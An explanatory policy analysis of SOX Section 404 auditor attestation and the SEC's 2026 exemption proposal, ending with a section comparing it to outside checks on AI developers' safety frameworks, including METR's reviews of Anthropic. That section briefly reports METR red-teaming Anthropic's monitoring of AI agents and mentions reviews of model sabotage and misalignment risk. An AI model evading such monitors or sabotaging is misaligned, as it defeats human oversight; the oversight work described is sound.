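Companies publish their total audit fees but not the share that pays for work on controls, so researchers have to estimate it. The GAO studied 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they first needed attestation. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay their auditor to look at the controls in advance. Fees rose by another $47,000 the year after.

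Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because growing companies pay more for audits. When the GAO controlled for revenue, companies with attestation paid about 19% more for audits than exempt ones. The GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

Attestation also takes up the time of the company's own staff, who have to answer the auditor's questions and find documents. In its May 2026 proposal, the SEC estimates that an average company spends 375 hours of staff time and $202,500 in outside fees on attestation each year. It values the time at $616 an hour, a blended rate for lawyers, accountants and managers. Including the outside fees, the total is $433,500. If accountants did all the staff work, at the SEC's rate of $348 an hour, the total would be $333,000.

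Finance executives and audit committee members told the GAO that attestation has become more expensive. One blamed the PCAOB's demands for an increase in the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls, from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024. The inspections that led auditors to report more weaknesses may therefore have also raised the cost of attestation. But in the GAO's sample, audit fees did not change significantly between 2019 and 2023.

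### Whether small companies pay more for their size

In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, cited by the GAO, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on average internally on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those with more than $10 billion spent around $1.8 million, so costs grow much more slowly than revenue. These figures include management's own assessment, which exempt companies must also pay for, but two studies that the GAO reviewed found the same pattern for total Section 404 costs.

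If the oven maker needed attestation, it would spend 1.4% of its $30 million revenue at the SEC's average cost of $433,500. It could hire a few more accountants with that money, and they might improve its controls more than an auditor's opinion would.

The SEC also cites Iliev (2010), *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, which compared small companies of similar size, some of which had to comply with Section 404 and some of which did not. Those that had to comply had significantly higher audit costs and lower stock returns. This comparison is a good way to isolate the law's effect, but in the early years of Section 404, companies above the threshold had to start management reports and attestation together, while those below it had to do neither. Iliev's results therefore probably overstate what a company saves by dropping attestation and keeping the management report.

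In another study the SEC cites, Zhang (2007) compared how companies' market values changed when the SEC announced that it was postponing the requirement. The length of a company's extension depended on its fiscal year-end. Among non-accelerated filers, whose median market value was $22 million, those with longer extensions gained 1.3% more in value than those with shorter ones. Among accelerated filers, with a median of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant. Investors seem to have thought a delay helped very small companies and perhaps did little for larger ones.

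The SEC's average of $433,500 a year also implies a heavier cost for smaller companies relative to their size. Over ten years, at the SEC's 7% discount rate, that amount is worth about $3.1 million today. This is 6% of the value of a company with $50 million of publicly held shares, but only 0.3% for a company with $1 billion. The larger company would pay more than the average, but even three times the average would be less than 1% of its value.

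### Whether investors in small companies gain less

Small, young and unprofitable companies are the most likely to have weak controls, so an auditor would probably find more weaknesses at a typical exempt company than at a typical audited one. According to Audit Analytics figures cited by the GAO, exempt companies issued 62% of restatements in 2023, although they make up about half of all companies.

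Attestation may still do less for their investors. Less money is at stake, and a company with almost no revenue may have fairly simple accounts. Many of these companies already report that their controls are ineffective, and an auditor would not change that conclusion.

The SEC has cited both smaller and larger size as reasons to exempt companies from auditor attestation. In 2020 it argued that companies with little revenue could do without attestation, partly because their accounting is simpler. In 2026 it argues that the larger companies it now wants to exempt could do without it because they have stronger controls and because analysts, journalists and institutional investors watch them more closely. Both arguments may be partly right. But the SEC concedes in a footnote that larger companies' controls may be stronger partly because auditors have been testing them, and that reliable accounts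 could matter more at larger companies.

Attestation might also make it cheaper for companies to raise money. The SEC cites a 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues of companies that had disclosed control problems and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors demanded on their shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the clean opinion. This is a large drop, but the companies had presumably also fixed their controls, so the auditor's opinion may explain only part of it.

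Executives' views are mixed. The SEC cites a survey from 2008 and 2009 in which company insiders thought the benefits of attestation outweighed its costs, especially once they had experience with it. Fewer people answered this question than other questions in the survey. A 2009 SEC staff study of finance executives reported that the costs of Section 404 as a whole exceeded its benefits.

### Whether attestation keeps companies off the stock market

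The number of companies filing annual reports on the SEC's domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC believes the cost of regulation contributed to the decline. However, the number of companies listed on US exchanges peaked in 1996, six years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so something else must have started the decline.

Some research supports the SEC. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) found that more companies went private after the Act. Leuz and Triantis (2008) found a jump in the number of companies that stopped reporting to the SEC and attributed it largely to the Act, although many of these companies also had poor prospects.

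Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that regulatory costs affect whether companies go public, but explain only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) blamed falling profits at small companies, which gave them more reason to become part of a larger business. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) pointed to looser rules for private investment, which made it easier for companies to raise money without going public.

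These studies mostly deal with regulation in general, of which attestation is only one part. Attestation is an especially unlikely reason for a company not to go public, because about 88% of the companies that went public in 2024 were emerging growth companies, which are exempt from it for up to five years. It could deter their founders only if they already worried about a cost that would begin in the sixth year. The SEC acknowledges that its proposal may have a limited effect on companies that think mainly about their first few years.

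### The exemptions of 2010, 2012 and 2020

Between 2003 and 2009, the SEC repeatedly postponed attestation for companies with a public float below $75 million because it thought they might have more difficulty preparing (SEC, 2026). Difficulty preparing is a good reason to give companies more time, but not to exempt them permanently.

Congress made the exemption permanent in July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, and tied it to the SEC's definition of an accelerated filer. The SEC had set the $75 million threshold in that definition in 2002 to decide which companies should file their reports sooner. Tying the exemption to the definition left the SEC free to move the threshold.

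The Dodd-Frank Act also told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. In April 2011, the staff reported that audit fees had risen steeply when Section 404 took effect, but that costs had fallen significantly since the 2007 audit standard and the guidance for management. They also found "strong evidence" that the auditor's work made companies' disclosures about their controls more reliable. The staff recommended keeping attestation for these companies and looking for ways to make it more efficient.

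A year later, Congress went in the other direction with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. It exempted emerging growth companies, which at the time could have revenue of up to $1 billion. A company of that size can usually afford an audit of its controls, so fixed costs do not explain the exemption very well. Congress wanted to encourage companies to go public, and the temporary exemption gave them time to adjust.

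A 2015 study by Dambra and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found that more companies went public after the JOBS Act. But the researchers attributed the increase to other parts of the law, which let companies file their plans confidentially and sound out large investors first. The GAO cites two 2017 studies which suggest that the relaxed rules left investors knowing less about emerging growth companies and led them to demand bigger discounts on the companies' shares. Because the JOBS Act relaxed many disclosure rules at once, we can't infer much about attestation from either the increase or the discounts.

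In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million and a float of up to $700 million by redefining accelerated filers. It argued that fixed costs weigh heavily on such companies and that, because they have little income from sales, they pay for attestation with money they could otherwise spend on hiring or investment. Small biotechnology companies made the same point in their letters to the SEC. One said it would save about $1 million that year and spend it on research.

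Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented. The majority considered exempting every "smaller reporting company", which would have included all companies with a float below $250 million, whatever their revenue. It decided against this because it was concerned that these companies' accounts would become less reliable and that investors would find it harder to make informed decisions.

### The proposal of May 2026

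Six years later, the SEC proposed to exempt companies with a float of up to $2 billion. The proposal would abolish the accelerated filer class and keep attestation only for large accelerated filers. To join that class, a company would need a float of at least $2 billion two years in a row and 60 months of reporting to the SEC, up from 12.

The 2026 proposal would exempt 1,596 companies, nearly three-fifths of those that now need auditor attestation. Of the newly exempt companies, 964 are currently large accelerated filers. About 81% of all companies would then be exempt, and together they account for 6.5% of total public float.

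The SEC says it wants to restore the balance of 2005, when it created the large accelerated class. That year, 18% of companies had a float above $700 million, and they held about 95% of the total float. Share prices have risen since, and the same threshold now covers 35% of companies and 98.8% of the float. A $2 billion threshold would return the class to roughly its 2005 size.

This is a reasonable argument about filing deadlines, which were the reason for creating the class, but a poor one about attestation, because in 2005 companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million also needed attestation. To restore the coverage of 2005, the SEC would have to adjust the $75 million threshold for the rise in share prices, which would put it far below $2 billion.

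The SEC also calculated how many companies would remain in the top class under other thresholds. The counts in every row after the first reflect the new requirements that a company be above the threshold for two years and have been reporting for 60 months.

| Threshold for the top class | Companies in the class | Share of total public float |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million, current rules | 2,115 | 98.8% |
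| $700 million | 1,665 | 95.2% |
| $1 billion | 1,480 | 94.8% |
| $2 billion (proposed) | 1,146 | 93.5% |
| $3 billion | 944 | 92.1% |

The new time requirements would remove companies with 3.6% of the total float even if the threshold stayed at $700 million. Raising it to $2 billion would remove only another 1.7%. Much of the market value that would lose attestation therefore belongs to new companies, some of them very large.

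### The SEC's estimate of benefits and costs

The SEC estimates the benefits of the whole proposal at $1.87 billion a year and the costs at $73,920. The benefits are companies' savings on attestation and on other disclosures that the proposal would shorten. The costs come from a new requirement to disclose unresolved comments from SEC staff, which would add three hours of paperwork to each of 40 annual reports.

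The SEC cites research linking ineffective controls to more restatements, fraud and insider trading, and to a higher cost of raising money. It puts no dollar figure on these possible harms because, it says, it lacks the data. The benefits it counts are about 25,000 times the costs only because it leaves out the main cost, which is the harm from weaker controls.

The SEC's estimate of the savings from ending attestation also looks too high. It multiplies $433,500 per report by 1,892 annual reports to get $820 million a year, although the SEC expects only 1,596 companies to lose the requirement. Using the smaller number, the savings are about $690 million a year. Even that figure includes some banks that would still need attestation under separate banking rules.

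The newly exempt companies are worth roughly $2.4 trillion, based on the SEC's figures for average float. Ten years of savings at $690 million a year are worth about $5 billion today, again at a 7% discount rate. So if weaker controls reduced the value of these companies by about 0.2%, investors would lose as much as they saved. None of the research on attestation could reliably detect such a small effect, so the proposal could easily be worthwhile or harmful on balance.

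The SEC expects any deterioration to be gradual, since auditors have recently tested these companies' controls. It also cites the study that found no decline after the 2020 exemption, but that exemption affected much smaller companies. If an audit would correct 3.5% of the newly exempt companies' reports, the rate Ge and colleagues estimated for smaller companies, about 56 more companies would wrongly report effective controls. The true number is probably lower because larger companies have fewer weaknesses, but each mistaken report would mislead investors with much more money at stake.

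### Critics and supporters

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler filing categories but asked the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. One of Georgiev's objections is to the 60-month rule, which would apply even to companies that already have attestation. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker that separated from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, but it would no longer need attestation because it has not been reporting under its own name for long enough. The same is true of GE HealthCare, with a float of $34 billion, and the social media company Reddit, with $21 billion.

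None of the arguments for exemption fits these companies well, because they can easily afford attestation, they are already public, and their auditors already examine their controls. Georgiev suggests that current large accelerated filers should keep their status, and that large companies created by future spin-offs should get a much shorter grace period. The SEC could adopt both changes and keep the rest of the proposal.

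Georgiev also objects to judging the proposal by the 6.5% of market value it affects. The securities laws require each company to inform its own investors, and someone whose savings are in one exempt company gains nothing from good controls at Apple. The SEC's measure makes more sense for people who own a little of every company through an index fund.

The proposal also faces a legal objection. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the SEC define which companies are accelerated filers, but Georgiev doubts that Congress meant the SEC to use this power to exempt most public companies from rules that Congress wrote for them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts sometimes require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes a change of great economic or political importance. The SEC's best reply is that Congress based its exemption on a definition that it knew the SEC could change.

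On October 30, a group of lawmakers asked the SEC to withdraw this and related proposals. They argue that companies stay private because the rules for private fundraising are too loose, and that weakening the rules for public companies will not bring them back to public markets. They note that companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025 through the most common exemptions from SEC registration, up from $588 billion in 2009. This fits the research by Ewens and Farre-Mensa, although the growth alone does not show how many of those companies would otherwise have gone public.

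Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. That would be about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies, close to the GAO's estimate. The firms may still be right about the value of their work, but investors should not rely on their word for it. The SEC adds that the largest audit firms, with less work on controls, might compete for smaller clients and take business from smaller firms.

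Supporters of exemption also have a financial interest, since companies would keep the money they now pay auditors for attestation. At the SEC's 2026 forum on small businesses, participants discussed the cost of attestation, the few staff that small companies can spare for it, and the difficulty of planning for it when a company's status depends on its share price on a single day. The proposal would make status more predictable by averaging the price over ten trading days and requiring two years above the threshold. The SEC could make these changes without exempting companies that are consistently above the current threshold.

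The comment period ended on July 20, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. In early November it finalized a rule that raised a size threshold for "small entities", but that rule is about investment advisers (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*) and does not change which companies need attestation.

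## Companies that pay for attestation without having to

An exempt company can still hire its auditor to examine its controls and publish the opinion, but few do. If that opinion is worth more to investors than it costs, companies would be expected to buy it without a legal requirement.

### The signalling argument

Suppose the oven maker is exempt, has good controls and reports that they are effective. A competitor with poor controls reports the same. Investors cannot tell which report is right, so they pay a little less for the shares of both companies. The oven maker can remove the doubt by paying for attestation. The competitor would struggle to do the same, because an auditor might well find the weakness and publish an adverse opinion. As more companies with good controls obtain attestation, investors should become more suspicious of companies without it.

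Economists call this signalling. The fee alone would not make the signal convincing, since both companies could pay it. In a working paper on exempt companies that volunteered for attestation, Brown, Pacharn and colleagues (2012) point out that it also risks exposing material weaknesses. That risk is much greater for the competitor.

Voluntary attestation works as a signal only if investors notice which companies have it, the gain exceeds the fee, and the managers who decide whether to buy it share in the gain.

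Investors in larger companies seem to notice when some controls go unaudited. A company that buys another business may leave it out of the audit of controls for the first year. In a study that CPA Practice Advisor (2019) describes, the shares of companies that did this fell when their annual reports disclosed the omission, by up to 0.44 percentage points in a day relative to buyers that had included the new business. The fall was larger if the acquisition was large relative to the buyer, or took place early in the year, when the buyer had more time to include it. This suggests that investors cared about the missing audit, although they may also have suspected that the new business had problems. Fewer analysts read exempt companies' reports, so investors in those companies may be slower to notice.

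The gain may also be too small to justify the cost. Suppose investors would value the oven maker at $50 million if they were sure its controls were effective, and at $46 million if they knew it had a material weakness. If 10% of exempt companies that claim effective controls are wrong, which is close to one reading of Ge and colleagues' estimate, investors should value the oven maker at $49.6 million on its claim alone. A clean opinion would add only $400,000, while ten years of attestation at the SEC's average cost would come to about $3.1 million in today's money.

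The calculation changes if every other company with good controls has attestation. Investors would then assume that a company without it has a weakness, so the oven maker would lose $4 million by going without. Either situation can last, because no company gains by going first when nobody has attestation, and none gains by stopping when all the companies with good controls have it. Investors may therefore value attestation even if few companies volunteer for it. But unless the audits also improve controls, the oven maker's shareholders are better off when nobody volunteers, because their company is then worth $49.6 million, compared with $46.9 million after paying for attestation.

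Managers may view voluntary attestation differently from shareholders. A chief executive who owns 2% of the oven maker would receive $8,000 of the $400,000 gain, but could lose the job if the auditor found something embarrassing. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC acknowledges that managers' interests may deter them from volunteering even when shareholders would benefit.

### What the GAO found in 2013

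When Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, it also told the GAO to study the effects. The GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) counted how many exempt companies had attestation anyway, and how many companies in each group announced restatements:

| Year | Exempt companies with attestation | Share of all exempt companies | Restated, with attestation | Restated, without attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
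| 2005 | 80 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2006 | 103 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2007 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

The number of companies that volunteered for attestation peaked in 2009, probably because some expected it to become compulsory the next year. The number fell by almost a third over the following two years.

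On average, 7.5% of the volunteers restated each year, compared with 8.9% of other exempt companies. If the volunteers had restated as often as the others in every year, there would have been about 135 cases instead of 111. Almost half of this difference comes from 2010, and the gap disappeared in 2011, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The GAO counted restatements in the year companies announced them, regardless of which year's accounts were wrong. If an auditor discovers an old error while examining the controls, the volunteers' restatement rate goes up, even though the attestation helped find the error. The comparison could therefore understate how useful attestation is. It could also overstate this if better-run companies are more likely to volunteer.

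The GAO also surveyed companies that had experience with attestation, including those that had volunteered in any year since 2004. Only about a quarter replied, and the estimates have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points. Among the volunteers, 63% thought the costs outweighed the benefits, and 19% thought the opposite. This is surprising because these companies chose to pay for attestation, but some had probably volunteered only to prepare for a requirement that never took effect.

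Among all companies with a market value below $10 billion that had obtained attestation, an estimated 80% thought it had improved their controls. Only 30% thought it had made investors more confident in them, and 16% thought it had helped them raise money. But 52% said attestation gave them more confidence in other companies' financial reports. Some of the benefit may therefore go to outsiders who do not pay the fee, and a company deciding whether to obtain attestation voluntarily has little reason to consider that benefit.

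Investors were more enthusiastic in the surveys that the GAO cites. In a 2010 survey by the Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the profession that sells attestation, almost two-thirds of individual investors said they were concerned about exempting small companies. In a 2012 survey by a PCAOB advisory group, over 60% of investors called the auditor's opinion on controls critical to their investment decisions, but the survey did not ask what they would pay for it.

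### From a recommendation to a check box

Investors cannot penalize a company for lacking an auditor's attestation if they do not know it lacks one. One company told the GAO that people assume every listed company complies with Section 404. While the exemption was temporary, the SEC required small companies to explain in their annual reports why they had no attestation. It dropped this rule in 2010, when the exemption became permanent.

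The GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to state explicitly whether they had obtained attestation. An estimated 57% of companies in its survey supported requiring exempt companies to disclose this. The SEC replied that investors could easily work it out from the annual report. Its officials also said the agency does not commonly make companies disclose whether they follow rules that do not apply to them, partly because this could influence what companies do. Under the signalling argument, that influence would be the main benefit of requiring disclosure.

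Seven years later, the SEC changed its mind and added a check box to the cover of the annual report to show whether the filing includes an auditor's attestation. *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), the rule that exempted most low-revenue companies, made the change. The SEC had not proposed the box but had asked for comments on the idea, and some commenters wanted it while none objected. Companies must also tag the box so that software can read it, which lets investors sort thousands of companies without opening their reports.

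The check box does not seem to have led many companies to volunteer. The SEC used it to estimate that less than 6% of exempt companies had voluntary attestation in 2024, about the same as in 2011. The comparison is rough because Congress and the SEC exempted other kinds of companies between those years. The 2024 figure may also include some banks that must get attestation under separate banking rules.

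About two in five exempt companies report ineffective controls, so they have no claim of effectiveness for an auditor to confirm. Even if all the companies that volunteer for attestation are among the other three in five, only about one in ten companies that claim effective controls pays an auditor to confirm this.

### Whether volunteers raise money more cheaply

If attestation reassures investors, companies that volunteer for it should be able to raise money more cheaply. Cassell, Myers and Zhou tested this in a 2013 working paper that the GAO cites. They found that exempt companies with voluntary attestation had a significantly lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, and a lower cost of debt. The GAO reports the direction of these results but not their size.

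The fall in the cost of equity at companies that fixed their controls gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk*, put such changes, whether increases or decreases, at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, cited in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard*, found that the cost of equity rose by 0.93 points when companies that had claimed effective controls in unaudited reports disclosed material weaknesses in audited ones. Investors must have at least partly believed the unaudited claims, or the cost of equity would not have risen so much.

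For a company worth $50 million, cutting the cost of equity by half a percentage point would be worth $250,000 a year to its owners. That is slightly more than the median increase in audit fees, $219,000, that the GAO reported in 2025 for companies that became subject to attestation. But if the oven maker's controls have always been good and investors already believe that, an auditor's confirmation would probably lower its cost of equity much less than it would for a company that has just fixed a problem.

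Savings on debt are even less likely to cover the fee. Kim, Song and Zhang (2011) found that companies with control weaknesses paid interest rates about 0.28 percentage points higher on bank loans. If attestation lowered the oven maker's rate by that much, the company would have to borrow $78 million to recover $219,000 a year, and its annual revenue is $30 million.

Share prices are another measure of what investors think. In November 2009, a House committee approved an amendment to make the exemption permanent. Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers*, found that exempt companies' shares fell on the announcement, and that most of the losses were at companies without voluntary attestation. Investors in those companies may have hoped for an audit of the controls. However, other news that day could have moved small companies' shares, and Zhang's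 study of the earlier postponements found that investors in very small companies welcomed a longer delay.

### How volunteers differ from other exempt companies

Volunteers might raise money more cheaply even without attestation. Brown and colleagues found that volunteers were more likely to have a Big Four auditor, effective controls and strong financial performance, and that more analysts followed them. The GAO's data on fees also suggest that these companies were larger. In 2011, audit fees averaged 1.2% of revenue at volunteers and 3.4% at other exempt companies, even though the volunteers were buying more auditing. A bank would probably offer better terms to a larger, more profitable company whether or not an auditor had examined its controls.

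Some small companies seem to volunteer for attestation to win back investors after an accounting failure, or to look credible before they raise money. A study that compares volunteers with other companies could then understate the value of attestation, because some volunteers started with a worse reputation.

If investors trust companies that volunteer for attestation because better companies tend to volunteer, the signal is working as intended. But that doesn't mean other companies could raise money more cheaply if the law required them to obtain attestation, because attestation would no longer set a company apart and companies with weak controls would receive adverse opinions. Investors also don't necessarily reward every volunteer. In *Internal control reporting and cost of bond financing*, Wang, Wu and Ho studied Chinese companies that chose to report on their controls before they had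 to, and found that bondholders rewarded only those whose controls and reports they thought were better.

### Why so few companies volunteer

McCallen and colleagues found that the companies the SEC exempted in 2020 rarely kept their attestation, even though they had already paid to prepare for it, their investors were used to seeing an auditor's opinion, and the new check box made it obvious when a company stopped. They interpret this as a sign that the companies did not think attestation was worth the cost.

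The SEC draws a similar conclusion from the low overall number of companies that volunteer. It argues that managers should be best placed to weigh the costs and benefits for their own company, but accepts that they may overlook benefits to outsiders.

Alternatively, managers may be avoiding scrutiny that their shareholders would want. Executives' complaints about the cost are weak evidence against this explanation, because executives would be the ones scrutinized. Researchers could test the explanation by looking at share prices when a company stops obtaining attestation. If shareholders agree that attestation is too expensive, the price should hold steady or rise. Researchers could also check whether companies with a few large outside shareholders, who can put pressure on managers, are more likely to keep attestation.

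Most exempt companies that go without attestation probably do so because of cost, since investors' doubts about a typical exempt company are too small to justify the fee. But when honest companies go without it to save money, a company with an unreported weakness can do the same without looking suspicious.

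## Who checks AI developers' compliance with their safety frameworks

An AI developer can usually decide whether an outsider checks its safety claims, much as a company exempt from auditor attestation can decide whether to pay for it. Many of those claims concern the developer's safety framework, its published rules for how it tests its most capable models and what safeguards they need. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing any model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat.

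When OpenAI finishes a new model, an outsider could ask whether the model is safe, which depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. The outsider could also ask whether OpenAI kept its commitment to test the model, classify the result correctly and have the safeguards ready before release. A developer could skip the tests and still release a harmless model, or follow every rule and release a dangerous one because it had set the threshold too high.

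Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework is the counterpart of the Section 404 review of internal control. A company's accounts can be correct while its controls are failing, and a developer's model can likewise be safe while the developer ignores its own framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew the same distinction in the October 2024 version of its framework, when it promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the framework's main procedures.

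The two questions are still connected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. If a developer promises to monitor every copy of a model that its staff use but monitors only some, a test of the model will not reveal the gap.

### What the law requires

Two US states and the European Union have rules on safety frameworks:

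| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| What the developer discloses about its own compliance | The steps it took to follow its framework, in a public report on each new model | Similar to California | Mainly reports to regulators, with public summaries where necessary |
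| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must an outsider check compliance? | No | No | No, but regulators can investigate |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and that the developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The developer must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this report covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the involvement of any third-party evaluators, and the steps the developer took to follow its framework.

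The transparency report is the closest thing in California to a management report on controls, but it does not have to include a conclusion about compliance. A developer can describe the steps it took without stating whether it took all the steps it had promised.

If a large developer makes a statement about its compliance, the statement must not be materially false or misleading. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the late amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

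The exception protects developers from punishment for honest mistakes, but it also limits what the ban can achieve. Like SEC enforcement, the ban works mainly against deliberate withholding and does little about problems that managers never found or rated as less serious than they were. For example, a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its monitoring covered every copy of a model would probably not be punished, provided the belief was reasonable.

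SB 53 also allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, even if the developer has made no false statement. The attorney general would first have to learn about the failure. Employees may be the best source of that information, and the law prohibits retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of the risks from using models internally, ordinarily every three months.

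A developer also writes the rules that it has to follow. Under Section 404, management cannot redefine "material weakness" after an embarrassing failure. A developer can change its framework, although SB 53 requires it to publish and explain material changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a developer to modify a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. That might produce sensible decisions about risk, but it would make a statement of compliance much less informative.

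California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent third parties, which is closer to attestation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor's 2025 bill, SB 53, left out the audits.

New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments align it with California's law. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation. The biggest difference from California's law may be who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of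 Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies' internal procedures.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest provision to a yearly self-assessment. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment must cover any cases where they did not follow the framework, and why. Under the code, they should also make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board assurance about risk management.

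Signatories must generally have independent outsiders evaluate their models, too, but those evaluators don't check whether the developer kept its promises. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate compliance itself or appoint experts to do it, and fine a developer that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information. Under the Act as passed, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026.

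### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are acceptably low. METR decides whether it agrees, so most of its reviews resemble the opinion auditors used to give on management's assessment.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer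 as a negative answer.

If METR had given an opinion only on the conclusion, as auditors once did with management's assessment, readers would not have learned about the problems with the survey. Anthropic had also shared non-public material with METR, so METR could look beyond the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on what METR had seen for its previous review, which covered a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. That evidence included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the sabotage report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

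METR has also tested some of Anthropic's controls directly. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. This resembles an auditor repeating a check to see whether it works, but an auditor would then give an opinion on the controls as a whole, and this exercise covered only some of them.

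The closest thing to a published finding on compliance is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from November 2026, which covers the August 2026 report. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But they thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which raised doubts about how Anthropic had applied its own rules.

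Crossing a threshold does not in itself break a commitment. A full compliance review would also need to establish what the framework required of Anthropic once its models had crossed the threshold, and whether Anthropic did it. Still, the finding is comparable to an auditor doubting how management graded a deficiency, and investors in a company exempt from auditor attestation would never see such a disagreement.

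### What changed in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made it part of the evaluators' role to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. The team has six members (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they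 would with colleagues.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

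Before this, METR had much weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Readers of a favorable review under those terms have to consider that an unfavorable one might never have appeared.

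Redactions mattered more than the veto in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, perhaps because the two sides had agreed on terms earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

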